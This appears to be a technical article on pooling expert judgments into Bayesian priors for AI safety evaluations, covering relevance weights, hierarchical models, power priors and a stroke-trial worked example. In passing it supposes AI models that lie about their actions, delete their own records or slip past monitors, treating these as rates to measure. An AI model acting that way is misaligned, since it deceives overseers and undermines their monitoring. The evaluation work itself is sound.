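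Logarithmic pools also give every expert with a positive importance weight a veto. If one of them assigns zero probability to rates above 5%, the pool does too, whatever the others think. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* that a very concentrated opinion can have a subtler version of this effect. Linear pools instead allow any value that at least one expert with positive weight considers possible. Ratings can act as vetoes too, since a single zero makes a geometric or harmonic mean zero, whereas the ordinary average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 is 0.57.

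Another possible requirement is that a pool should keep two things independent if every expert considers them independent. Suppose an optimist gives a 10% probability to a high misbehaviour rate and a 10% probability to a high monitor miss rate. A pessimist gives each 90%, and both experts consider the two independent. The linear pool gives each a probability of 50%, but it gives a 41% probability that both are high, where independence would imply 25%. This may be reasonable, since discovering that the misbehaviour rate is high would suggest that the pessimist is also right about the monitor. A logarithmic pool would keep these two parameters independent, but Dietrich and List report that neither kind of pool can preserve every judgement of independence unless it follows a single expert. They also doubt that a pool should preserve accidental independence.

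These properties cannot all hold at once. A pool that has marginalisation and preserves unanimous opinions must be linear, and a linear pool has external Bayesianity only if one expert has all the weight. Genest, a statistician, similarly showed that any rule satisfying two appealing axioms must ignore all but one opinion. Dietrich and List (2023) prove in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that, outside trivial cases, no rule that meets two mild conditions can stop experts from pulling the result towards their own view by misreporting it.

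Averaged ratings are just as easy to manipulate as averaged probabilities. If four experts' ratings average 0.3 and a fifth expert believes the right rating is 0.5, reporting 0.5 makes the overall average 0.34, while reporting 1.0 makes it 0.44. This is a concern when an expert works for the company whose model needs approval. Ratings are easier to protect than probabilities, though, because the ratings of different studies don't have to add up to a fixed total. The analyst can use the median of an odd number of ratings, which an expert already above the median cannot raise by exaggerating. The analyst can also vary the experts' importance weights from study to study, for example by giving a monitoring specialist more weight on studies of monitors. Dietrich and List show that varying the weights this way for probabilities can make the combined probabilities incoherent.

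### Choosing the importance weights

Weighting experts equally is the obvious starting point, since it requires no judgement about who the best experts are. But it gives a careless expert as much influence as a well-informed one.

Some organisers base the weights on reputation, using citations or the experts' opinions of one another. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts to build priors for the flow of steel through the US economy. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, their paper on the work, reports criticism that reputation-based methods often exclude people from industry and produce inaccurate priors. The same could happen with AI evaluators, because an engineer who has run hundreds of tests may have published nothing. Self-ratings avoid this problem but give more weight to confident experts. Tishkovskaya and colleagues used rank-sum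 importance weights, which the section on the stroke trial explains.

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answer. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The expert's weight is proportional to C × K. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much as this expert did. The information score K is higher when the expert's distributions are further from flat.

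For example, suppose a careful expert's four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 answers. These counts match the targets, so C is 1. If a bolder expert's counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3, that expert's 90% ranges contain only 70% of the answers, and C is about 0.10. Even if the bolder expert's information score is twice as high, the careful expert receives 83% of the weight.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviews 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of them, but the comparison favours performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test would use the real target questions, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers often set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. In *Out-of-Sample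 Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether two invasive fish would become established in Lake Erie, performance weights did somewhat worse on questions not used to set them but still beat equal weights.

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke was assessing his own method, so independent tests would be valuable, but the result is a good reason not to assume that experts are well calibrated.

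None of this evidence concerns relevance ratings, which have no known answers. The organisers could instead test experts on ranges, which can be checked. They could take two published tests, reveal one model's misbehaviour rate and ask each expert for a range for the other's. After 10 or 20 such questions, they would know how often each expert's ranges contained the published rate. This would measure the skill that matters most here, and it would also work for the panels of simulated experts discussed in a later section.

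Another option is to learn the weights from the new data. Carvalho and colleagues put a prior on the weights in a logarithmic pool and update it along with the parameter. In one example, four experts gave the probability that a unit would survive as 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%, and 9 out of 10 units then survived. With one of the priors they tried, the experts' average weights became 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23, so ten observations barely moved them from equality. Methods that choose the weights by optimisation produced much less equal weights. One gave all the weight to the expert who had said 70%, because that expert's prior was the most spread out.

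Carvalho and colleagues simulated three experts with estimates of 10%, 50% and 90%, and found that considerable uncertainty about the weights remained even with very large samples. This is because the data provide information about the weights only through the parameter. After 10,000 runs, the analyst knows the misbehaviour rate almost exactly, but still has only one number to compare with the experts' predictions.

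Learned weights can still protect against a bad prior. Carvalho and colleagues also studied a 1978 flu outbreak at an English boarding school, combining a vague prior for how contagious the flu was with an informative one based on past outbreaks. The two priors had equal weight on average before the data were included. This outbreak spread unusually fast, and the average weight of the informative prior fell to 0.23, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.79. An AI safety analyst could use the method to detect a conflict between past studies and new tests, but it can't set the weights before testing begins, when the prior is most needed.

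### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement among experts is only a sign of reliability, as Rietbergen noted, and experts who share a mistake will also agree. This is a reason not to give experts less weight just because they disagree with the group, whether by dropping extreme ratings or by basing the importance weights on how close each expert is to the average.

Suppose four experts rate a study of last year's model at 0.8 and a fifth rates it at 0.1. The fifth knows that the developer has since added a training stage that changes how the model handles its own records. The simple average is 0.66. Dropping the outlier raises it to 0.8 but discards the rating of the only expert who knew about the new training stage. Group discussion might not help either. Dong and colleagues list several known problems with it, including strong personalities dominating the group and people failing to share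 information that only they have.

Outliers are often wrong. If the experts' errors are independent, an expert far from the average is probably also far from the truth. Some outliers have misunderstood the task, as one of Rietbergen's experts did at first.

Averaging ratings reduces independent errors, but experts on AI evaluation read the same papers and often worked at the same companies, so their errors are probably correlated. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With eight experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.56σ², so the panel is only as accurate as about 1.8 independent experts. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that its ratings are right, and an outlier may be the only member with independent information.

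The best response to an outlying rating is to ask the expert for the reason behind it. If the expert misunderstood the scale, the organisers can explain it and collect a new rating. If the expert knows something that the others don't, the organisers can share it in another Delphi round. If the disagreement remains, the analyst should keep the rating at full weight and report how the prior changes without it. Organisers who want to give poor judges less weight should base the weights on performance on seed questions, which at least measures accuracy.

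### Treating the answers as data

Pooling combines the experts' answers without modelling the errors in them. *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012) instead treats each answer as a noisy measurement and uses a hierarchical model to represent the sources of noise. This model is separate from the hierarchical model of past studies because its units are people. In its fullest form, an expert's answer is the expert's underlying opinion plus an error in expressing it. Opinions within a school of thought vary around that school's typical opinion, and the schools vary around an overall centre. The fitted model gives a prior that allows for all three kinds of variation.

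The main benefit of the hierarchical model is that a large group of like-minded experts cannot simply outvote a small one. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Albert and colleagues simulated ten experts from one school and two from another, then compared their model with a linear pool and with a single bell curve based on the experts' average mean and variance. The bell curve was narrow and did not reflect the smaller school's views. The linear pool showed the full disagreement, and the hierarchical model was in between, with its peak shifted slightly towards the smaller school. Wrongly splitting ten similar experts into two schools did little harm, because all three methods still gave similar results.

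Albert and colleagues also asked five French experts, three from the Institut Pasteur and two from the agricultural research institute INRA, how many mice would die from a dose of *Listeria* bacteria. The linear pool had two peaks. The hierarchical model had one peak, but it gave a death rate below 20% a higher probability than the single bell curve did. They say that they compared their model only with simple methods and did not aim to show that it was better.

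The same idea could apply to relevance ratings. If ten experts from one company rate a study at 0.8 and two outsiders rate it at 0.2, the simple average is 0.7, while the average of the two groups is 0.5. A hierarchical model would usually give a result between these, depending on how similar the ratings within each group are. It could also correct for experts who rate every study harshly. However, most panels are too small for the model to estimate so many kinds of variation. Even with the five French experts, Albert and colleagues had to simplify the model because they had too little information. The model also cannot detect an error that all the experts share, because their answers are its only data. For a panel of four to eight people, it is probably simpler to calculate the weights with and without grouping the experts and see whether the prior changes much.

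### When to leave the disagreement unpooled

Sometimes the experts' priors are so far apart that the analyst should not pool them at all. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for building and checking priors in clinical trials, recommends measuring their overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient. This is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. For two Normal priors with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by D, it is

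BC = exp(−D²/(8s²))

Penn advises that pooling is reasonable when the coefficient is close to 1, but may hide a real disagreement when it is low, and that the analyst should report such a disagreement separately. The coefficient is 0.006 for the optimist and the pessimist above, so a pooled prior would describe neither of their views. It is 0.39 for the two experts on the coding assistant, so whether to pool their ratings is less clear. There is no natural cut-off, but the analyst can check whether the disagreement affects the decision.

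For example, the release rule from the first section requires a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%. After 50 clean runs, the model passes under the first expert's Beta(1, 99) prior, as before, but fails under the second expert's Beta(2, 8) prior, which gives an upper bound of 7.8%. The analyst should report both results and how many more tests would resolve the disagreement. With about 150 clean runs in total, the model would pass under both priors.

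## What a relevance weight does inside the prior

In the hierarchical model, a lower pooled weight increases the variance of a study's true value around the common centre, so the study's result counts less in estimating that centre. This is roughly what the experts intended, but the effect on the width of the prior is less obvious and can be the opposite of what they intended.

### The model, line by line

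The model comes from *Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates*, and Tishkovskaya and colleagues fitted it with their panel's weights. For outcome l in study m, it has three lines:

estimate_ml ~ Normal(p_ml, V_ml)

logit(p_ml) ~ Normal(μ_m, σw²/w_ml)

μ_m ~ Normal(μ, σb²/w_m)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the second entry in each bracket is a variance.

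The first line describes sampling error, with variance V_ml around the true rate p_ml. For counts of failures, an analyst should replace this line with a binomial distribution, as Spiegelhalter and Best did for repeat hip operations. Otherwise a study with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so it counts as perfectly precise.

The second line describes how outcomes differ within one study. Suppose an evaluation measured how often a model deleted its own records and how often it lied about its actions. The logits of the two true rates vary around the system's own mean, μ_m. The variance is σw² for an outcome weight (w_ml) of 1 and twice that for a weight of 0.5.

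In the third line, the systems' means vary around the overall centre μ, with variance σb² when the study weight w_m is 1. This σb² is the τ² in the formal definition of relevance, so dividing it by the weight gives τ² + d², the ordinary variance plus the variance from mismatches. The line assumes that the systems are exchangeable once the weights have allowed for those mismatches.

The target system has no estimate yet, so only the last two lines apply to it, both with a weight of 1. Its true logit is normally distributed around μ with variance σb² + σw². Adding the uncertainty about μ gives the predictive distribution, which becomes the prior. Without the relevance weights, this is the "meta-analytic predictive" prior, which *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) describes as widely used in clinical trials.

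The model's unknowns also need priors. Tishkovskaya and colleagues gave μ a Normal prior with a variance of 10,000, which is almost flat, and gave σw and σb uniform priors between 0 and 5. With only one outcome per study, the data cannot separate σw from σb. The examples below have one outcome per study, so they set σw to zero and drop the outcome weights.

### How strongly each study pulls on the centre

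Let y_m be the logit of study m's estimate and s_m² its sampling variance on the logit scale, which is roughly 1/(n p(1 − p)) for n runs and a rate of p. The estimate differs from μ for two independent reasons: the system differs from the centre, and the study had finitely many runs. The variances add up to s_m² + σb²/w_m. For a given σb, the best estimate of μ weights each y_m by the inverse of its variance, so study m's pull is

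A_m = 1/(s_m² + σb²/w_m) = w_m/(σb² + w_m s_m²)

and the estimated centre is the sum of A_m y_m divided by the sum of A_m.

If sampling error is negligible, the pull is w_m/σb², so halving the weight halves the pull. If sampling error dominates, the pull is close to 1/s_m², which does not depend on relevance. The table compares two studies that both found a failure rate of 5%.

| Past study | σb | Pull at weight 1 | Pull at weight 0.25 | Reduction |
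|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 20 runs | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 1,000 failures in 20,000 runs | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 75% |
| 1 failure in 20 runs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 1,000 failures in 20,000 runs | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 75% |

When systems are similar (σb = 0.3), cutting the small study's relevance to a quarter reduces its influence on the prior by only a fifth, because the study's noise already limited that influence. If expert time is short, organisers should use it to rate the large studies, because those ratings affect the prior most.

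The table also shows that a large study cannot dominate through size alone. When σb is 1 and both studies are fully relevant, the large one has a thousand times as many runs but only about twice the pull. A study's pull cannot exceed w_m/σb², however many runs it has or outcomes it measures. Measuring more outcomes gives a more precise estimate of that system's own mean, but the study still covers only one system.

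### Three past systems

Suppose three past systems misbehaved in 2%, 10% and 30% of runs, with so many runs that sampling error is negligible, and experts gave the studies weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. All figures in this example are our own calculations, not results from the clinical papers.

On the logit scale the three rates are −3.89, −2.20 and −0.85. The weights add up to 1.75, so the studies have 57%, 29% and 14% of the pull. The centre is

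μ = (1 × −3.89 + 0.5 × −2.20 + 0.25 × −0.85)/1.75 = −2.97

which is a rate of 4.9%. The usual estimate of σb² is the weighted sum of squared distances from the centre, divided by the number of studies minus one:

σb² = (1 × 0.92² + 0.5 × 0.78² + 0.25 × 2.13²)/2 ≈ 1.14

This makes σb about 1.07. The variance of the predictive distribution is the sum of σb², for the new system's distance from the centre, and σb²/1.75, for the uncertainty about where the centre is. The total is 1.79, which gives a standard deviation of 1.34. The 95% interval for the new system's rate runs from 0.4% to 41%. This is a "plug-in" interval, because it treats the estimate of σb as exact.

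The prior's centre, 4.9%, is its median. The mean rate is higher, about 8.9%, because the upper tail is long, and the mean is the better figure for expected harm.

If all three weights are 1, the centre is 9.0% and the interval is 0.3% to 76%. The graded weights move the centre towards the most relevant system and narrow the interval considerably. Giving less weight to the 30% system, which is both the least relevant and the furthest from the centre, accounts for less than half of the narrowing.

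### Why calling every study less relevant narrows the prior

Now suppose the experts reconsider and halve all three weights, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. They have become less confident that any of these systems is a good guide, so the prior should become wider. Instead, it becomes narrower:

| Weights | Estimated σb | Centre | 95% plug-in interval | Probability of a rate above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
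| 1, 1, 1 | 1.53 | 9.0% | 0.3% to 76% | 20% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.9% | 0.4% to 41% | 5.6% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.75 | 4.9% | 0.6% to 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 | 0.34 | 4.9% | 0.9% to 22% | 0.8% |

Halving the weights also halves the probability that the new system is worse than the worst of the three. As the weights shrink towards zero with their ratios fixed, the interval approaches 1.0% to 20%, so an expert panel that considered the studies almost worthless would get the most confident prior.

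σb² and the weights enter the model of the past studies only as the ratio σb²/w_m. If the analyst halves every weight, the estimate of σb² can halve too, which leaves each ratio unchanged, and the model fits the three results exactly as well as before. The data can therefore identify the ratios between the weights but not their overall scale.

The target system breaks this symmetry, because the model always predicts it with a weight of 1. If c multiplies all the weights, the variance of the prediction is

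σb²/1.75 + c σb²

where σb² is the original estimate of 1.14. The first part, the uncertainty about the centre, does not change with c. The second, the new system's own distance from the centre, shrinks in proportion to c.

The algebra behind this result is correct. The past results have a fixed amount of scatter. When the weights are lower, the model attributes more of that scatter to mismatches, which leaves less for ordinary variation between systems. The target has no mismatch with itself, so the model places it closer to the centre. This reasoning would be sound if the experts were judging shares of variance, and if the mismatches pushed some results up and others down around the right centre. But an expert who lowers every rating probably means that the past systems are weak evidence about the new one, which is a reason for a wider prior.

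The same effect explains most of the difference between the first two rows of the table. Multiplying the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 by 1.71 keeps their ratios but raises their average to 1, the same as the equal weights, and gives an interval of 0.2% to 55%. On the logit scale, the interval is 6.9 units wide with equal weights, 6.3 with the rescaled weights and 5.2 with the original graded weights. So about a third of the narrowing comes from weighting some studies more than others, and the rest comes from the lower average weight.

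Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights*, found a related fault in another method. Its discrepancy weights run the other way, from 0 for a fully relevant study to 1 for an irrelevant one. They argue that raising a study's weight should always reduce the precision of the prior, but in the older version of the method it did not always do so. With the settings of their two-study illustration, the precision is 20 when both studies are fully relevant. Raising one study's weight to 0.1 reduces the precision to 3.7, but when that weight is raised to 1, the precision rises again to 10.

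The problem there was the formula for combining the studies. Whitehead and colleagues fixed it by adding up the studies' precisions, and the same three cases then give 20, 10.8 and 10.1. They also rescaled the weights so that each step has an equal effect on the sample size, because experts cannot choose sensible values on a scale where almost all of the effect occurs below 0.2. The hierarchical model needs a different fix, but a good test of it is their requirement that the prior should not become more confident when experts lower all their ratings.

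### Anchoring the scale

One repair is to give the target its own weight, w_T, so that its true logit has variance σb²/w_T around the centre. If w_T is the average of the study weights, the interval is 0.2% to 55% before and after the halving, because the scale cancels. Using the average amounts to assuming that the new system is about as unusual as a typical past one. It stops the prior from narrowing, but it also prevents a panel that gives every study a low rating from widening it. The analyst could ask the experts for w_T directly, but they may find it hard to rate a system's relevance to itself.

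A better repair is to fix σb using outside information, so that lower weights can only make the centre less certain. Suppose the analyst has good reason to set σb at 1.07 before seeing the ratings. The interval is 0.4% to 41% with the original weights, as before, and widens to 0.2% to 52% with the halved ones. The probability of a rate above 30% rises from 5.6% to 8.7%.

| Repair | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 | All weights halved |
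|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% to 41% | 0.6% to 31% |
| Target has the average study weight | 0.2% to 55% | 0.2% to 55% |
| σb fixed at 1.07 | 0.4% to 41% | 0.2% to 52% |

Spiegelhalter and Best avoided the problem in a similar way. They gave the between-study standard deviation of their hip data a Normal prior with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because they expected true hazard ratios to vary by about 50% in either direction. The prior kept the between-study standard deviation near 0.2, so their interval widened each time they lowered the weights.

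Asking experts for ranges instead of ratings gives the mismatches a fixed scale, but the analyst still needs a separate basis for setting the ordinary variation, σb. When σb is 1.07, the halved weights correspond to mismatch variances of 1.14, 3.41 and 7.96. Suppose the experts' ranges implied these same variances, and the analyst added them to an unknown σb² and estimated σb² from the three results. The mismatches would more than account for the scatter, so the estimate of σb would fall to zero and the interval would be 0.7% to 18%.

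Analysts can test whichever repair they use by halving all the weights and checking what happens to the interval. The test takes a few minutes and needs no further input from the experts.

### How little three studies reveal about the spread

The plug-in intervals above leave out the uncertainty about σb, which is very large. With three studies, the estimate of σb² uses only two independent pieces of information. For the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the estimate of σb is 1.07, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 6.7. At the lower end, 95% of equally relevant systems would have odds of misbehaviour within a factor of 3 of the centre, compared with a factor of about 500,000 at the upper end.

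According to *Bayesian model averaged meta analysis in medicine* (2021), the median meta-analysis in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, includes only three studies. Evaluators of AI systems will often have no more than three studies of a specific misbehaviour, so the prior for σb largely determines the result.

Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, examined this choice for meta-analyses of two to five studies. They discuss several priors:

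- A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. It treats small values of the spread as about equally plausible and makes large ones increasingly unlikely.
- Half-Student-t and half-Cauchy priors have a similar shape but allow more probability for very large values.
- A uniform prior with no upper limit needs at least three studies to give a usable result at all, and even then it tends to make intervals too wide.
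- Inverse-gamma priors were once a common default because they simplify the algebra in a related problem. Röver and colleagues advise against them, since the results depend on small details of the settings and the priors often put too much probability on very large spreads.

For the three systems, with the original weights, the choice matters a great deal:

| Treatment of σb | 95% interval for the new system's rate |
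|---|---|
| Fixed at the estimate, 1.07 | 0.4% to 41% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.6% to 31% |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 0.2% to 54% |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 5 | 0.01% to 96% |

Tishkovskaya and colleagues used the last prior with 16 studies, which were enough to rule out most of the range from 0 to 5. Three studies rule out very little of it, so the upper limit of 5 determines much of the interval. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA warns more generally that when the data contain little information about a parameter, a supposedly uninformative prior can give weight to values that everyone knows to be unlikely, with a large effect on the estimates.

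A half-normal prior also reduces the scale problem without fully solving it. With a scale of 1, halving all the weights changes the interval only from 0.2%–54% to 0.2%–53%. For three studies with negligible sampling error and any half-normal prior, multiplying the weights by c makes the variance of the prediction proportional to

√c + 1/(1.75 √c)

Halving the weights lowers this by about 4%, while dividing them by ten raises it by 35%. The prior stops σb from shrinking as fast as the weights do, so the growing uncertainty about the centre eventually has the larger effect. A small drop in confidence still narrows the prior slightly, which fails the test above, but the panel can no longer produce a confident prior by dismissing every study.

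The half-normal prior also needs a scale. A retina specialist with five clinical studies had seen scales of both 0.5 and 1.0 used and asked a statistics blog which scale to choose. The reply, in *You don’t need a retina specialist to know which way the wind blows* (2020), was that an informative prior can help when there are only five groups. The choice has less effect once the new study has data of its own. For a fetal monitoring trial with one earlier study to draw on, *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (2020) puts the earlier study's maximum average share of the new estimate at 27.5% with a scale of 0.5 and 21.3% with a scale of 1.

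Neither scale necessarily applies to AI. The medical examples mostly concern treatment effects, which compare two groups in the same trial, so many differences between hospitals cancel out. A misbehaviour rate involves no such comparison. The odds of misbehaviour in the 30% system are 21 times those in the 2% system, a difference that would be extraordinary between trials of the same drug. A scale of 1 therefore seems a better starting point than 0.5, and overestimating the spread is usually the safer error because it widens the prior.

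It would be better to learn the scale from data. *Meta-analysis with a single trial* describes how to do this when a treatment has only one trial, which can't show how much effects vary between trials. The method uses the Cochrane Database to estimate how much the effects of the same treatment typically vary between trials, and takes that as the prior. On average across the database, this performed better than assuming no variation. AI evaluators could do something similar with published tests that measured the same misbehaviour in several models. Each behaviour would give a rough estimate of σb, and a few dozen behaviours would show which values are typical. The resulting scale would not depend on the ratings or the three results at hand.

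### The power prior

The power prior discounts past data in a different way. Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, give its standard definition, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. The analyst starts with an initial prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the past data raised to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ (likelihood of past data at p)^a × initial prior(p)

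If the power a is 0, the past data have no effect, and if it is 1, they count as much as new data. For k failures in n past runs and a flat initial prior, the resulting prior is Beta(1 + ak, 1 + a(n − k)), so each past run counts as a fraction a of a new one.

Multiplying a past study's counts by a relevance weight, a, is easy to explain to experts. But it can make the prior badly overconfident when the study is large, because it makes the past data less precise without allowing for the new system having a different failure rate. Suppose a past system failed in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, and the experts consider it only one-tenth relevant. With a = 0.1, the study still counts as 1,000 runs with 300 failures. The prior is Beta(301, 701), with a 95% interval of 27% to 33%. Even with a = 0.01, the interval is only 22% to 40%.

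With several studies, the prior's 95% interval can even exclude every observed failure rate. Suppose the three systems at 2%, 10% and 30% each had 10,000 runs, and the analyst used 1, 0.5 and 0.25 as powers. The discounted data would amount to 1,450 failures in 17,500 runs, and the interval would be 7.9% to 8.7%. Given the same weights and results, the hierarchical model gives an interval of 0.4% to 41%.

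*Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* lists the power prior among methods that treat the past and new parameters as "equal but discounted". According to *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017), using a single power for all past studies adds a weakness, because the prior cannot adapt to differences among those studies.

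The two methods do agree exactly in some cases. For one past study, Normal data, a flat prior on the centre and a known between-study variance, Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that they give the same answer when

a = s²/(2σb² + s²)

where s² is the past study's sampling variance. The variance σb² counts twice because the past system and the new one can both differ from the centre. With 3,000 failures in 10,000 runs, s² is about 0.00048 on the logit scale. If σb is 1, the matching power is about 0.00024, so the 10,000 runs count as 2.4. A million past runs would also count as about 2.4, since the between-study variance sets the limit.

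Giving the past study a relevance weight w replaces 2σb² with σb²(1 + 1/w). A weight of 0.1 makes the 10,000 runs count as about 0.4 of a run, while a power of 0.1 makes them count as 1,000. Rietbergen's question is about how much of a study's information to include. The answer is a power, so the analyst cannot simply use it as a relevance weight.

*Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) concludes from the formula that the power measures variation between studies relative to sampling error. The same power can therefore describe very different beliefs. If a past study found a rate of 30% in 10,000 runs, a power of 0.1 matches a σb of 0.05. With the centre at 30%, nearly all systems would then have rates between 28% and 32%. If the study had only 100 runs, the same power would match a σb of 0.46, and the range would be 15% to 51%. The range widens only because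 the study had fewer runs, and the number of runs should not affect an expert's view of how much systems differ.

Some analysts estimate the power from the data, but one past study and one new one are too few to estimate it precisely. Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with a psychology experiment on how people interpret labels for those who hold an opinion. The original study, with 1,577 participants, found an effect of 0.21. One replication found exactly the same effect, but with a uniform prior on the power, the 95% interval still ran from 0.12 to 1. Another replication found an effect of 0.44, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.62. Even an infinitely large replication that agreed perfectly would make high powers only slightly more plausible than low ones. Estimating σb is difficult for the same reason, since both require estimating a variance from two results.

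*Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) extends the matching formula to several past studies. The powers must depend on one another, because each additional study also helps to locate the centre. If there are K past studies, all very large and equally relevant, the matching prior has a variance of σb²(1 + 1/K). With σb at 1 and rates near 30%, one such study is worth 2.4 runs, three are worth 3.6, and any number of them is worth at most 4.8. Shen and colleagues suggest setting a prior for the between-study variance first, then using the connection to convert it into powers.

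For a new AI system, using the hierarchical model directly is simpler because its main assumption, the size of σb, is then explicit. The power prior is more suitable when the past runs tested the same model in the same conditions and the only doubt is how much of the data to trust. For example, an evaluator might give last month's runs half weight because the logs are incomplete. The old and new runs then share one underlying rate, so treating their parameters as equal is reasonable.

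## A complete example from a stroke trial

Tishkovskaya and colleagues applied the whole method, from literature search to deciding how many patients to recruit, for a trial in stroke units in the UK's National Health Service. The trial would test a structured bladder programme for patients who were incontinent after a stroke. It would assign whole stroke units to the programme or to usual care, so the planners needed an estimate of the intracluster correlation coefficient.

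### Why the trial needed the correlation

The intracluster correlation coefficient, ρ, is the share of an outcome's variance that lies between clusters, which here are stroke units:

ρ = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units)

If ρ is 0, two patients from the same unit are no more alike than two from different units. If ρ is 1, all the patients in a unit have the same outcome, so a second patient adds no information.

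With m patients in each unit, the trial needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The team wanted an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a difference of 2.52 points on a symptom score with a standard deviation of 8.32. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 342 patients. With 12 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.03, the design effect is 1.33, which raises the requirement to about 455.

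Small differences in ρ matter a lot because the team could realistically recruit only 40 to 50 units. With 40 units of equal size, the trial needs 480 patients if ρ is 0.03 and 600 if it is 0.05. If ρ is above about 0.117, the trial cannot reach 80% power no matter how many patients each unit recruits.

The team had already run a feasibility trial, *Identifying continence options after stroke (ICONS)*, with 413 patients in 12 stroke services. Its estimate of ρ was 0.00, which is only about 1.6 standard errors below 0.05 by the variance formula that Tishkovskaya and colleagues used. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to show whether the full trial needed 360 patients or 600.

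### Sixteen trials and eight raters

The team searched two databases for cluster-randomised stroke trials published up to June 2014 and kept those that reported a correlation. They found 16 trials, including their own, with 34 estimates of it between 0 and 0.40. The trials varied widely: one tested goal-setting with 41 rehabilitation patients in New Zealand, and another tested software for preventing further strokes with 11,391 patients of British family doctors. Only two were about incontinence. Even the feasibility trial differed from the new trial, because its estimate concerned whether patients were incontinent at all, while the new trial would measure how severe their symptoms were.

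Eight members of the trial team rated the studies. They included stroke researchers, nurses, methodologists and a stroke survivor. Each received a leaflet explaining the method and a spreadsheet summarising the trials. A statistician first led a session in person, where they rated a few studies together and discussed what relevance meant. They then revised those ratings, rated the remaining studies privately and returned their answers by email.

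The ratings still differed considerably. Some raters consistently gave much higher or lower weights than others. The panel disagreed more about the more relevant studies, except for the feasibility trial, which had the highest weights but the narrowest spread. This is unsurprising, since the raters belonged to the team that had run it.

The new trial's primary outcome may have changed after the experts gave their ratings. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial* (Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues, 2015), a conference abstract that describes the rating exercise, gives the outcome as the frequency of incontinence. The 2023 article gives it as severity. The abstract may have described the outcome loosely. But if the outcome did change, the outcome weights were set for a slightly different outcome from the one in the final model.

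### How two raters lost most of their influence

Before pooling the ratings, the team checked how well the raters agreed, using the correlations between raters and Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of scores rises and falls together. Two raters did poorly on these checks, so the team reduced their importance weights, although a rater who disagrees with the group may still be right.

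They used rank-sum weights, which convert a ranking into importance weights. With eight raters, a rater ranked r receives 9 − r points, and the importance weight is that rater's share of all the points. The team ranked six raters joint first and the other two joint eighth:

- Each of the six received 8 points and each of the two received 1, for a total of 6 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 50.
- The six therefore had importance weights of 8/50 = 0.16 each.
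- The two had importance weights of 1/50 = 0.02 each, or 4% of the total between them.

The treatment of ties made this harsher than necessary. A common convention gives tied raters the average of the ranks they occupy, which would be 3.5 for the six and 7.5 for the two. The importance weights would then have been about 0.15 and 0.04, a ratio of just under 4 instead of 8.

Suppose the six raters gave a study 0.8 and the two gave it 0.2. Equal importance weights would produce a relevance weight of 0.65, while the team's weights produce 0.78. The correlation checks cannot detect a rater who is generally harsh or generous, because a rater who scores every study at half the level of the others still correlates perfectly with them.

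### The prior, and the first sample size

The team put the pooled weights into the hierarchical model described in the previous section. The resulting prior for ρ had a median of 0.0296 and a 95% interval of 0.0013 to 0.330. Half of its probability lay between 0.012 and 0.068.

| Summary of the past estimates | ρ |
|---|---|
| Median of the 34 estimates | 0.05 |
| Mean of the 34 estimates | 0.098 |
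| Mean weighted by outcome relevance | 0.103 |
| Largest estimate | 0.40 |
| Median of the hierarchical prior | 0.0296 |
| Mean of the hierarchical prior | 0.061 |

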